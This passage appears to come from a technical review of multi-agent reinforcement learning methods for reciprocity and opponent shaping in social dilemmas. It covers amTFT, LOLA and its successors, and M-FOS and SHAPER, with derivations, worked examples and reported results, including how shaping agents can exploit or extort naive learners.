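Noise can make reciprocators punish each other repeatedly over a single mistake. Suppose two amTFT agents with the settings of the worked example cooperate until one defects by mistake. The other punishes it for two rounds. The first agent cannot tell this punishment from a new defection, so it starts its own two-round punishment, which ends one round after the other's. The other agent treats that last round as a new defection, and the cycle begins again. Over each three-round cycle, each agent receives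 5, 1 and 0 in some order, an average of 2. Two tit-for-tat players do better, averaging 2.5 after a single mistake.

Raising the threshold to 3 would prevent this after one mistake, but would let a co-player defect once without punishment. A higher α deters defection more strongly but makes each false alarm more harmful. In the Coin Game, amTFT can also misjudge a harmless move, but its self-play score of 63 suggests that such errors were rare or brief.

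When players have unequal roles, they may disagree about what counts as cooperation. amTFT defines it as maximising the total reward, but a co-player may have a different standard of fairness. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a game where two players get nothing unless they choose the same option. One option gives them rewards of 4 and 1, and the other gives them 2 each. An agent that maximises the total prefers the first, and one that dislikes inequality may prefer the second, so both get nothing if neither gives way.

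In an unequal version of the Coin Game, amTFT sometimes treated a co-player's attempt to share rewards more evenly as defection and punished it. So Stastny and colleagues let the agent check, before punishing a co-player, whether that co-player was following another acceptable standard. This increased cooperation but made the agent easier to exploit, because an agent that accepts two standards ends up following whichever one a stubborn co-player prefers.

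Unequal roles cause a different problem for imitators, which judge their own actions with a network trained on the innovator's actions. This makes sense only if both have the same possible moves and payoffs. RQA also assumes that the agent can learn about its co-player by swapping places, but the payoffs need not be identical. In self-play, RQA still reached full cooperation when one player in the prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 9, 7, −2 and −4 instead of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The order of the outcomes was the same for both players, so the inequality was mild.

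In larger groups, punishment is harder to direct at the right agent. If an agent in Clean Up stops cleaning because one neighbour never helps, everyone gets fewer apples. Eccles and colleagues add that there may be no single cooperative policy to use as a standard. The best outcome in Clean Up requires some agents to clean while others eat, so an agent that never cleans may be free-riding or doing its share. Their experiments avoided part of this difficulty because all four imitators followed the same innovator. They did not test groups with several innovators that behaved differently.

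### Does built-in reciprocity count as learned?

All four designs at least partly build in reciprocity, rather than leaving agents to discover it while pursuing only their own reward in the game. For amTFT and RQA, the designers wrote the rule for when to retaliate, and the agents learned the policies that the rule uses. Imitators and Reciprocators learned when and how to respond, but only because the designers rewarded them for it.

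Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that giving both agents an extra reward could turn the dilemma into a cooperative game, but reply that they reward influence on the co-player, not cooperation itself. Their formula supports this, since multiplying a negative balance by a harmful influence also produces a positive reward. As with inequity aversion, however, the motive still comes from a reward added to the original game.

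The co-players provide better evidence about self-interest because they kept their original rewards. These were the learners facing amTFT and RQA, the innovators in Eccles and colleagues' experiments, and the independent learners paired with Reciprocators. They became more cooperative because their partners' responses made cooperation more rewarding. But like Sandholm and Crites's patient Q-learners facing tit-for-tat, they did not need to learn to retaliate. The innovators returned to free-riding without their imitators, which suggests that they had not learned to enforce cooperation themselves.

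Even a designer who cares only about their own agent's score has a reason to build in reciprocity. In the Coin Game, amTFT scored higher than a selfish agent against a co-player that was still learning. Methods that model a co-player's learning are designed to let the agent discover this advantage itself.

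## Agents that anticipate a co-player's next update

In the designs described so far, reciprocity came from a built-in retaliation rule or extra reward. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA; Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses neither. A LOLA agent maximises only its own return in the game, but it calculates what that return will be after its co-player's next update.

### Deriving the shaping term

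LOLA raises the agent's return J₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two players' policy parameters and Δθ₂ is the gradient step that the agent expects from an independent co-player:

Δθ₂ = η ∂J₂/∂θ₂

The look-ahead rate η is the learning rate that the agent attributes to its co-player. If the step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the agent's return after it:

J₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ J₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ ∂J₁/∂θ₂

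Since Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, LOLA differentiates through it and changes θ₁ in the direction

∂J₁/∂θ₁ + η (∂J₁/∂θ₂)(∂²J₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

An independent learner would use only ∂J₁/∂θ₁. Everything after the plus sign is the shaping term, in which ∂J₁/∂θ₂ measures how much the agent gains from a change in the co-player's policy, and ∂²J₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ measures how much the agent's policy alters the co-player's incentive to make that change.

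Differentiating the approximation in full would also produce the term η (∂J₂/∂θ₂)(∂²J₁/∂θ₁∂θ₂), because the co-player's step changes how the agent's own parameters affect its return. Foerster and colleagues omitted this term to focus on influencing the co-player's update, and left its effects to later work.

### Why the shaping term favours tit-for-tat

A small example illustrates the shaping term. An agent cooperates with probability a after its co-player cooperates and b after its co-player defects. The co-player cooperates with probability q regardless of past moves. All three probabilities start at 1/2, the payoffs are those of the standard prisoner's dilemma, and each player's objective is its average reward over a long game.

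The agent gains 3.5 for each unit by which q rises. Raising a increases the co-player's incentive to cooperate by 3 per unit, and raising b reduces it by 4 per unit. The two parts of LOLA's update are then:

| Probability | Own gradient | Shaping term | Total at η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate after cooperation (a)** | −0.75 | 3.5 × 3 × η | 0.30 |
| **Cooperate after defection (b)** | −0.75 | 3.5 × (−4) × η | −2.15 |

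An independent learner would lower both a and b, its probabilities of cooperating after the co-player cooperates and after the co-player defects, and drift towards defection. The LOLA agent raises a and lowers b, which moves it towards tit-for-tat. It does this even though the co-player is not yet responding to anything, because its update includes the effect of its own policy on the co-player's next update.

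However, the shaping term outweighs the immediate loss from cooperating only if the look-ahead rate η is large enough. In this example, if η is below 1/14, the agent lowers both probabilities, as an independent learner would. The formula also does not favour fairness, because the agent gains from any influence that raises its own return, even if the co-player is left with a smaller share.

### LOLA's results

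Foerster and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma in which each player receives −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 0 and the cooperator receives −3. The agents had memory-one policies and a discount factor of 0.96. After 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round and pairs of independent learners averaged −1.98. When the agents estimated the gradients from sampled games, LOLA agents averaged −1.17.

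The reported share of tit-for-tat play was 81.0 per cent for LOLA with exact gradients, 66.4 per cent for LOLA with sampled games, and 20.8 per cent for independent learners with exact gradients. The last figure probably includes some players whose responses resemble tit-for-tat but who still end up defecting against each other. If a fifth of the independent learners had actually settled into tit-for-tat cooperation, their average payoff would have been about −1.8.

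Foerster and colleagues also asked whether a selfish player would choose to use LOLA. They paired different learning rules in the prisoner's dilemma and recorded the average rewards, the row player's first:

| | Independent co-player | LOLA co-player |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent learner** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

Switching from independent learning to LOLA increases an agent's reward whichever of the two rules its co-player uses. A LOLA agent somewhat exploits an independent learner, earning more than its partner, but the partner still earns more than it would with another independent learner. A more sophisticated agent that expected its co-player to use LOLA earned only −1.17 against a LOLA agent, so agents had no incentive to switch from ordinary LOLA to this version. These comparisons cover only gradient-based learners, and Foerster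 and colleagues note that an adversary searching more widely might still exploit LOLA.

In Matching Pennies, independent learners kept moving between predictable strategies. LOLA agents using exact gradients reached the equilibrium of random play in 98.8 per cent of cases. This may be because LOLA accounts for how the co-player's next update would exploit any predictable pattern.

In the Coin Game, about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour, whereas independent learners collected both colours indiscriminately. The share fell to about 60 per cent when each agent had to infer its co-player's policy from observed moves. These results come from ten runs on the early version of the game, before its code was corrected.

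### How LOLA fails in the Tandem game

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, constructed a game in which anticipation makes both players worse off. Two riders sit on a tandem bicycle, facing in opposite directions, and push on the pedals with forces x and y. Each prefers to pedal forwards, but both suffer if their forces do not cancel. Each rider tries to minimise a loss:

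L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x

L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

For an independent learner, the slope of the loss is 2(x + y) − 2, so both riders stop adjusting when x + y = 1. If they push equally hard, each applies a force of 0.5 and has a loss of 1 − 1 = 0.

Now let both riders use LOLA with a look-ahead rate of 0.1. Rider 1 expects rider 2 to change y by −0.1 × [2(x + y) − 2]. Each extra unit of x would therefore make rider 2 reduce y by a further 0.2. A unit of y costs rider 1 2(x + y), so the shaping term adds −0.2 × 2(x + y) = −0.4(x + y) to the slope. The riders stop adjusting when

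2(x + y) − 2 − 0.4(x + y) = 0, which gives x + y = 1.25.

Each rider now applies a force of 0.625 and has a loss of 1.25² − 1.25 = 0.3125. Both push harder because each expects the other to ease off, but neither does. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant". The best joint outcome is a loss of −0.25 each, at x + y = 0.5, and LOLA moved the riders further from it than independent learning did.

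Letcher and colleagues analyse the version of LOLA that restores the part of the derivative that Foerster and colleagues dropped. The riders do worse in this version, settling at x + y = 4/3 with a loss of 4/9 each. A smaller look-ahead rate reduces the error but also weakens the shaping that LOLA needs in the prisoner's dilemma.

### SOS and convergence

Letcher and colleagues first considered removing the shaping term. In the resulting method, LookAhead, each agent responds to its co-player's predicted update without trying to influence it. LookAhead leaves the riders at x + y = 1, but its agents mostly defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

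Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) multiplies the shaping term by a number p between 0 and 1, which it recalculates at every update. The value of p must be small enough that the shaping term never reverses the direction LookAhead would take. When the ordinary gradients become small, meaning the players are near a resting point, p must also not exceed the squared length of the combined gradient.

In the Tandem game, each rider's ordinary gradient is 0.1 when x + y = 1.05, so p is at most 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The shaping term is then too weak to stop x + y from moving back towards 1, and it vanishes at x + y = 1. In 300 runs, SOS reached an average loss of 0 and LOLA 4/9. In the prisoner's dilemma, SOS agents played tit-for-tat about as often as LOLA agents did.

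Letcher and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, SOS converges to a stable resting point if it starts close to one. The proof does not establish which resting point a pair of agents will reach from a random start, so the evidence that SOS leads to cooperation comes from experiments.

### COLA and mistaken beliefs about the co-player

When two LOLA agents play each other, each wrongly models the other as an independent learner. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) tried to correct this in *COLA*. One approach is to have each agent model its co-player as a LOLA agent, then as an agent that models its own co-player as a LOLA agent, and so on. With small look-ahead rates, these models soon come close to what the co-players do. With large rates, each extra level can increase the mismatch. In the Tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 1, a measure of the mismatch rose from 128 for LOLA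 to 131,072 after six levels.

COLA looks for the end point directly. Let f₁ and f₂ be the two players' updates, which depend on both players' parameters. They are consistent if each is the best gradient step given the other:

f₁ = −α ∇₁L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)

f₂ = −α ∇₂L₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)

The rate α is both the learning rate and the look-ahead rate. COLA trains two neural networks to represent f₁ and f₂ by reducing the difference between the two sides of each equation. The agents then use the trained networks to update their policies.

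Consistency does not cure the failure in the Tandem game. Solving the equations for simple linear updates at a rate of 0.1 gives the last row of this table:

| Learning rule | Total force x + y | Loss for each rider |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent learning** | 1 | 0 |
| **LOLA, shaping term only** | 1.25 | 0.3125 |
| **LOLA, full derivative** | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| **SOS** | 1 | 0 |
| **Consistent updates** | 1.17 | 0.20 |

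The riders no longer misjudge each other's next step, but each still expects to gain by pushing the other back. Willi and colleagues prove more generally that consistent updates can move players away from stable resting points. This contradicts an earlier hypothesis that LOLA moves players away from these points because of its mistaken assumption.

In experiments, COLA converged over a wider range of look-ahead rates than LOLA. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, correcting the agents' beliefs led them to cooperate and earn close to the best possible joint reward, but they did not learn tit-for-tat, the clearest sign of reciprocity.

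### POLA and the choice of parameters

LOLA may make different updates to two programs that behave identically but store their policies differently, because a gradient step depends on the parameters as well as on the behaviour they produce.

In the example with a, b and q, this can reverse the direction of the LOLA agent's update. Suppose the co-player stores u = 2q instead of q. Its behaviour is the same, but a gradient step on u with a learning rate of 0.1 changes q by only a quarter as much as before, as if η were 0.025. This is below the threshold of 1/14, so the LOLA agent now lowers its probability of cooperating after cooperation, which moves it towards defection instead of tit-for-tat.

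Zhao and colleagues found the same problem in experiments. When they transformed the parameters of memory-one policies without ruling out any policy, LOLA never found tit-for-tat. It also failed with neural networks when the reward for cooperating was low, though after tuning it always succeeded with ordinary tables of probabilities.

Their method, POLA (proximal LOLA), limits how much an agent's behaviour changes rather than how far its parameters move. The agent chooses a new policy π₁′ to maximise

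J₁(π₁′, π₂′) − β D(π₁, π₁′)

Here D measures the difference between the old and new probabilities of each move, and β sets the penalty for changing them. The co-player's expected policy π₂′ solves the same kind of problem for the co-player's return, given π₁′. Every term depends only on behaviour, so agents that behave alike before an update also behave alike after it.

An exact solution is usually impractical to compute, so the practical versions take many small gradient steps. Zhao and colleagues tested one in a prisoner's dilemma where recurrent networks could respond to the whole history of play. LOLA agents often learned to defect in every round, while POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other and mostly defected against a co-player that always defected. POLA worked about as well when agents had to infer their co-player's policy, though in the Coin Game this made them slightly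 less cooperative.

POLA needs many simulated games for each update, and the experiments gave the agents an accurate simulator. POLA also doesn't solve the problem that COLA addresses, because each agent still assumes that its co-player updates without anticipating anyone else's update.

### LOQA and value estimates

Simulating a co-player's updates and differentiating through them takes a lot of computing time and memory. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, avoid this by assuming that the co-player chooses moves according to how valuable they are to it. If Q₂(s, b) is the return that the co-player can expect after making move b in situation s, its predicted probability of making that move is

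π̂₂(b | s) = exp Q₂(s, b) / Σ exp Q₂(s, b′)

where the sum runs over all its possible moves. Suppose that cooperating is worth 20 to the co-player and defecting is worth 21. It then cooperates with probability 0.27. If the agent starts to retaliate and this reduces the value of defecting to 19, the probability rises to 0.73. The agent can therefore steer its co-player by changing what each move earns, without simulating how the co-player learns.

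LOQA changes the agent's parameters in the direction

average of Σₜ A₁(t) ∇ [log π₁(aₜ | sₜ) + log π̂₂(bₜ | sₜ)]

where aₜ and bₜ are the players' moves in step t. The advantage A₁(t) is how much better the agent did after these moves than it could usually expect in that situation. The part with log π₁ is an ordinary policy gradient, which makes successful moves more likely. The part with log π̂₂ changes the agent's behaviour so that moves by the co-player that helped the agent become more valuable to the co-player too. The agent estimates this effect from the rewards recorded in completed games.

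In the prisoner's dilemma, LOQA learned a policy close to tit-for-tat in about 15 minutes on one graphics processor. Aghajohari and colleagues noticed that longer training made the policy worse. Once the agents cooperated all the time, their games contained no defections to learn from, and the agents became less likely to retaliate.

In the 3×3 Coin Game, LOQA agents earned an average of 0.30 per step with each other, compared with 0.35 for agents that always cooperated. Against an agent that always defected, they earned −0.05, close to POLA's −0.03. Training took two hours, compared with eight for POLA. The agents trained against copies of themselves and up to 10,000 earlier versions. Removing either type of opponent made them somewhat less cooperative with each other or easier to exploit.

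LOQA's advantage was greater on larger grids, where an agent needs more moves to retaliate by taking a coin. All three LOQA runs met a strict standard for both cooperation and resistance to defectors on grids up to 6×6, and two of three did so at 7×7. No POLA run met it on any grid larger than 3×3. However, Aghajohari and colleagues set the standard this high because LOQA scored so well on large grids, and they used POLA's published settings without adjusting them for grid size. The comparison is good evidence that LOQA takes less compute to run, but weaker evidence that POLA could not succeed on larger grids.

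LOQA cannot influence a co-player that ignores the value of its own moves, such as a scripted defector. It also requires a fixed list of possible moves, so it does not work in games where a player can choose any quantity.

### Advantage Alignment

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) simplifies LOQA's idea further. If a co-player's move has helped the agent, the agent benefits from making that move more valuable to the co-player, which it can do only through its own later moves. Whether a later move should become more likely therefore depends on how the agent has fared so far and how the later move affects the co-player.

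The method replaces the agent's advantage in an ordinary policy-gradient update with

A*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ [Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)] A₂(t)

The sum covers all earlier steps k, so the bracket measures how well the agent has recently done compared with what it expected. A₂(t) is the co-player's advantage in the current step, and β controls the strength of the shaping. The signs of the two factors give four cases:

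| Agent's recent results | Current move helps the co-player | Current move harms the co-player |
|---|---|---|
| **Better than expected** | More likely | Less likely |
| **Worse than expected** | Less likely | More likely |

Suppose β = 1, γ = 0.9, and defecting now would give the agent an advantage of 1 and the co-player an advantage of −2. If the agent's advantage in the previous round was −2, the adjusted advantage of defecting is 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × −2) × (−2) = 4.24, so retaliation becomes more likely. If the agent's previous advantage was 2, the adjusted advantage is −2.24, so defecting becomes less likely.

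This formula resembles the Reciprocator's extra reward, which also multiplies a record of past treatment by the agent's current influence on its co-player. The Reciprocator's designers added that reward to give the agent a motive to reciprocate, whereas Duque and colleagues derive their formula from maximising the agent's own return against a co-player that responds to incentives. If the co-player does not respond to incentives, the derivation no longer shows that reciprocating serves the agent's interest.

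Duque and colleagues prove that LOQA's shaping term has the same form as Advantage Alignment's, apart from a weighting factor, and that LOLA's has a similar form under a restrictive assumption about the co-player's parameters. They also prove that the Advantage Alignment term is zero at a Nash equilibrium. This avoids the kind of failure seen in the Tandem game, but it also means the term does not move agents out of mutual defection once they have fully settled there.

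### Results in the Coin Game, negotiation and Commons Harvest

In the Coin Game, Duque and colleagues compared Advantage Alignment with LOQA, POLA and fixed strategies, using ten separately trained agents for each learning method. Advantage Alignment performed about as well as LOQA. Its agents cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators, and permanent defectors could not exploit them. Duque and colleagues report a penalty of 3 points for losing a coin instead of the usual 2, so the scores are not comparable with those from other versions.

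The negotiation game was a simplified relative of Deal or No Deal. In each round, both players name a number from 0 to 5 for each item. A player that names p when its co-player names p′ receives the following reward for an item it values at v:

pv / max(5, p + p′)

Each item is worth 5 to one player and 1 to the other. In the experiments, a cooperator names 5 for items it values more and 1 for the rest, while a defector names 5 for everything. With one item of each kind, the formula gives these rewards, the row player's first:

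| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4.33, 4.33 | 2.67, 4.67 |
| **Defect** | 4.67, 2.67 | 3, 3 |

The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma with a small temptation to defect. Selfish PPO learners named high numbers for everything. PPO learners trained on the sum of both players' rewards cooperated with each other, but selfish learners exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted agents that always defected. In a sample game, they defected at first and gradually moved towards cooperation.

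The largest test was the open version of Commons Harvest in Melting Pot, where five copies of the tested agent played alongside two exploiters and each agent saw only part of the map. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a reference exploiter scores 1, Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63 over two scenarios, and no other method exceeded 0.94. Its agents also kept more patches of apples alive for longer.

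This score comes from the best of ten training runs, chosen under the rules of an earlier Melting Pot contest, so it shows what the method can achieve but not how often it succeeds. The result is also clearer evidence of restraint than of reciprocity, because Duque and colleagues did not test whether the agents harvested less carefully when others overharvested.

These results for LOQA and Advantage Alignment come from their designers' own experiments. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) adapts Advantage Alignment to language models.

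### What each method must know about the co-player

All six methods use information that a self-interested co-player might prefer to hide:

| Method | Information about the co-player | Assumption about its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **LOLA** | Rewards, and policy parameters or a model fitted to its moves | Takes one gradient step |
| **SOS** | Loss function, parameters and gradients | Takes one gradient step |
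| **COLA** | Loss function, parameters and gradients | Also anticipates the agent's update |
| **POLA** | Rewards, and policy parameters or a model fitted to its moves | Improves its return while limiting changes in behaviour |
| **LOQA** | Moves, rewards, and action values or an estimate of them | Prefers moves with higher values |
| **Advantage Alignment** | Moves and rewards, used to estimate its advantages | Prefers moves with higher values |

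Replacing parameters with value estimates makes the information easier to obtain, since an agent can estimate values from what happens in the game. But the agent still has to know what the co-player is rewarded for. Duque and colleagues made the players' values public in the negotiation game because their method would otherwise have had an unfair advantage over PPO, which does not use the co-player's rewards.

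The agents need their co-players' rewards only while they are learning, but Lee and colleagues point out that every update requires them. After training, a LOQA or Advantage Alignment agent can play a stranger with its policy frozen, responding only to what it observes in the game. To keep learning from those games, it would need the stranger's rewards for each update.

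## Agents trained over a co-player's whole learning history

LOLA looks only one update ahead. Across a hundred updates, an agent may have better options, such as encouraging its co-player to cooperate and exploiting it later. Differentiating through that many updates is impractical, and the gradient estimates become very noisy. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduces M-FOS, which avoids these derivatives by treating the co-player's entire learning history as one long game and using ordinary reinforcement learning to find a good strategy for it.

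### The meta-game

Lu and colleagues call this longer game the meta-game. It has the same parts as an ordinary repeated game, on a larger scale:

| | Repeated game | Meta-game |
|---|---|---|
| **One step** | A round | An episode and the co-player's update |
| **Situation** | The previous moves | Both players' policies |
| **Choice** | A move | The agent's policy for the next episode |
| **Reward** | The payoff for the round | The agent's return for the episode |

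The co-player's learning rule determines how the situation changes between steps. The agent doesn't need a formula for this rule, because it can try different policies and see how the co-player's behaviour changes.

In the prisoner's dilemma, one complete run of the meta-game, or lifetime, goes as follows:

1. Both players start with random memory-one policies.
2. They play an episode with these policies.
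3. The co-player, an independent learner, takes one gradient step.
4. The M-FOS network takes the two policies from the last episode as input and outputs the agent's five cooperation probabilities for the next one.
5. The players repeat steps 2 to 4 until they have played 100 episodes.
6. The training algorithm adjusts the network to raise the agent's total reward over a lifetime. The next lifetime starts with a new random co-player.

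A simplified lifetime of five episodes shows why this can pay off. Suppose that the co-player cooperates with probability q whatever happened before, starting at 1/2, and adjusts q with a learning rate of 0.1. The agent plays tit-for-tat for three episodes and then always defects. With the standard payoffs, the average rewards per round are:

| Episode | Agent's policy | q | Agent's reward | Co-player's reward | Agent's reward if it had defected from the start |
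|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Tit-for-tat | 0.50 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 3.00 |
| **2** | Tit-for-tat | 0.70 | 2.61 | 2.61 | 2.60 |
| **3** | Tit-for-tat | 0.86 | 2.84 | 2.84 | 2.20 |
| **4** | Always defect | 0.99 | 4.95 | 0.01 | 1.80 |
| **5** | Always defect | 0.89 | 4.55 | 0.11 | 1.40 |

An agent that considered only the current episode would defect from the start, since this earns 3 instead of 2.25. Over the whole lifetime, however, the agent earns 17.2 if it plays tit-for-tat first and 11 if it always defects. M-FOS trains on the lifetime total, so it can learn to give up reward early.

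### Why the result is extortion

Lu and colleagues used the same payoffs as Foerster and colleagues: −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defects, 0 for the defector and −3 for the cooperator. Against an independent learner, M-FOS averaged −0.51 per round and the learner averaged −2.14. Lee and colleagues re-ran the experiment and got about −0.48 and −2.17.

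If the players had settled on mutual cooperation, each would have earned about −1. Their rewards differ only in rounds where one player defects alone, and then by 3 points, so an average gap of 1.63 means that M-FOS defected against a cooperating learner in at least 54 per cent of rounds, with earlier rounds in each episode counting for more because of discounting.

M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperative enough, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and outright defection. The learner's policy moved back and forth in response. The learner could have secured −2 by always defecting, so a fixed extortionate policy could not have kept an optimally responding co-player below −2. M-FOS could keep the learner below −2 because the learner takes small steps, and M-FOS switched policies before the learner found its best reply to the current one.

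To remove this advantage, Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against a co-player that could see the agent's next policy and calculate a near-optimal reply before playing. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, while the most an agent can earn from a co-player that gets at least −2 is −0.5. M-FOS's policies were close to the extortion that Press and Dyson described, with a nearly linear relation between the two players' rewards.

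M-FOS's results against a LOLA agent depended on how Lu and colleagues trained the M-FOS network. With PPO, M-FOS earned −1.03 and LOLA −1.02, about the same as mutual cooperation. With a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many randomly altered networks, M-FOS earned −0.73 and LOLA −2.09. The main results table reports the better of the two methods for each pairing. M-FOS can therefore exploit LOLA, but training over a co-player's whole learning history does not always lead to exploitation.

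### Training two M-FOS agents together

When both players use M-FOS, neither has to model the other's updates, which avoids an endless chain of agents modelling each other. But each agent is still an independent learner in the meta-game, and the outcome again depends heavily on how the agents are initialized.

Lu and colleagues therefore introduced a curriculum. Each M-FOS agent at first trains only with independent learners. The probability of meeting an independent learner then falls gradually from 1 to 0, and the agent trains with the other M-FOS agent the rest of the time. By the time the two agents train mainly with each other, both have learned to reward cooperation and punish defection, which gives each a reason to cooperate.

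After this curriculum, the agents averaged −1.01 per round in the prisoner's dilemma and mostly played policies close to tit-for-tat. Lu and colleagues did not report a comparison without the curriculum, but Lee and colleagues' results suggest that training with another M-FOS agent matters. M-FOS agents trained only against independent learners had one of the lowest self-play scores of any method tested, while pairs trained with the curriculum earned 2.99 out of 3.

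In Chicken, two LOLA agents kept driving straight at each other and averaged −86, where a crash gives each player −100. Two M-FOS agents averaged −0.01. Against LOLA, M-FOS earned −0.94 when it started from a random policy, because LOLA committed to driving straight after its first update. When M-FOS could also learn its opening policy, it earned 0.5 and LOLA earned −1.5. Which of two shaping agents gives way can therefore depend on which acts first.

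### M-FOS in the Coin Game

In the Coin Game, a policy is a neural network with too many parameters for M-FOS to output directly, so Lu and colleagues used two recurrent networks. The outer network takes the games of the last episode as input and produces a short list of numbers. The inner network chooses the agent's moves, using these numbers as an additional input. The outer network keeps its memory throughout the lifetime, while the inner network resets its memory at the start of each episode.

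A lifetime had 16 episodes of 16 steps. M-FOS scored 44.3 against a PPO learner, which scored -24.6. Two PPO learners scored about 4.3 each, and two M-FOS agents trained with the curriculum scored 20.6 each. Against M-FOS, the PPO learner took a growing share of coins of its own colour, so M-FOS had made it more cooperative while exploiting it.

The cooperative result is harder to reproduce than the exploitation. Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce this curriculum in the three Coin Game runs mentioned earlier, two of which failed. Two of their three runs against a PPO learner passed their check, and the average score exceeded the published one.

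### SHAPER and two kinds of memory

SHAPER, which Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, replaces the two networks of M-FOS with one. This recurrent network chooses the agent's moves directly and keeps its memory across episodes, clearing it only when a new lifetime begins with a new co-player.

Khan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of information that this memory can hold. History covers the current episode, and an agent needs it for policies such as tit-for-tat. Context covers the co-player's earlier episodes and shows how the co-player's policy is changing.

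In a test of the value of context, SHAPER's co-player stopped learning after two episodes of the prisoner's dilemma, so SHAPER no longer had a reason to encourage it to cooperate. SHAPER switched to defecting against co-players that had stopped as cooperators, and also defected against those that had stopped as defectors. Its average reward was −0.8, compared with −1.25 for a version without context.

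Clearing SHAPER's memory after every episode of Matching Pennies reduced its average reward from 0.5 to 0 when episodes lasted two rounds. When episodes lasted 100 rounds, the reward stayed at 0.5 because the agent had time to work out the co-player's current policy within each episode. Memory across episodes therefore matters most when a single episode reveals little about the co-player.

A third difficulty is that the co-player learns from many parallel games, while each copy of SHAPER's memory records only one of them. Khan and colleagues averaged the memories across games, but this made little difference to SHAPER. Averaging did help M-FOS learn faster in the prisoner's dilemma, perhaps because M-FOS keeps less context.

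### Larger environments

Khan and colleagues tested the methods in the prisoner's dilemma with 100 rounds per episode, in the Coin Game, and in IPD in the Matrix, a larger game similar to Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena in SocialJax. In this last game, agents see only part of an 8×8 grid. When one agent hits another with a beam, both receive payoffs based on the "cooperate" and "defect" coins they hold. For example, an agent with one "cooperate" coin and three "defect" coins cooperates with probability 0.25.

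The comparison included the Good Shepherd, a simpler method by Jan Balaguer and colleagues (2022) that keeps one policy for the whole lifetime and has no memory. Each cell gives the average reward of the agent on the left, then that of the independent learner it faced. Rewards are per round in the prisoner's dilemma and per episode in the other games.

| Agent | Prisoner's dilemma | Coin Game | IPD in the Matrix |
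|---|---|---|---|
| **SHAPER** | −0.1, −2.8 | 4.6, −3.4 | 22.4, 21.5 |
| **M-FOS** | −0.6, −2.3 | 3.1, 2.3 | 15.5, 23.9 |
| **Good Shepherd** | −1.0, −1.3 | 5.4, −4.2 | 16.2, 24.4 |
| **Independent learner** | −2.0, −2.0 | 0.5, 0.3 | 5.6, 5.6 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, SHAPER heavily exploited the other learner. By the same calculation as before, it defected while the learner cooperated in at least 90 per cent of rounds. When Lee and colleagues trained SHAPER with shorter episodes and lifetimes, it earned 2.97 per round with the standard payoffs, slightly below their pass mark of 3.15.

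The Coin Game was a poor test of memory, since the Good Shepherd, which has none, did as well as SHAPER. Khan and colleagues found that an agent can often tell from the current screen what happened earlier. For example, if both agents and a coin are on the same square, the agents have almost certainly just gone for the same coin. This qualifies Lerer and Peysakhovich's claim that an agent without memory cannot respond to earlier behaviour in this game.

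A skilled agent can also do well in the Coin Game by reaching every coin before a beginner does, which leaves the beginner nothing to learn from. Khan and colleagues therefore changed the game so that each player's view is centred on itself. They then checked that a beginner could still learn to collect coins against a fully trained opponent.

In IPD in the Matrix, SHAPER and its co-player each earned about four times as much as each of two independent learners playing together. SHAPER picked up most of the "defect" coins early in the co-player's lifetime, which left mainly "cooperate" coins. The co-player then earned rewards while holding "cooperate" coins and began collecting more of them. By the end, "cooperate" coins made up about 40 per cent of SHAPER's coins and 60 per cent of the co-player's, compared with about 10 per cent for independent learners.

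This is good evidence that shaping can benefit both players. It is weaker evidence of reciprocity, because SHAPER limited which coins the learner could collect, and that limit could encourage cooperation even if SHAPER never retaliated. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) extends this work to language models.

### What this kind of training costs

M-FOS and SHAPER do not need the co-player's rewards, unlike the methods in the previous section. In matrix games, M-FOS needs the co-player's policy after every episode, whereas SHAPER uses only its own observations. Both need a very large amount of simulated play. Lee and colleagues trained M-FOS for the prisoner's dilemma on about 420 million episodes, using 1,024 updates of 4,096 lifetimes each.

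Khan and colleagues trained SHAPER with evolution strategies, which make random changes to a network and move it towards the versions that earn more reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, they used 5,000 generations of 1,000 versions each, which would take 50 billion rounds even if each version played just one lifetime of 100 episodes. Training for IPD in the Matrix took about five days on eight graphics processors. Switching to a training method that needs less compute may not work, since M-FOS trained with PPO earned only 7.4 in that game, not much more than an independent learner.

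The amount of training needed also rises steeply with the size of the game. In *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, Fung, Wan and colleagues (2024) studied a version of M-FOS that uses a table instead of a neural network. They proved an upper bound on the number of samples it needs to learn a near-optimal strategy, up to a constant error. The bound grows exponentially with the number of situations, moves and agents in the underlying game.

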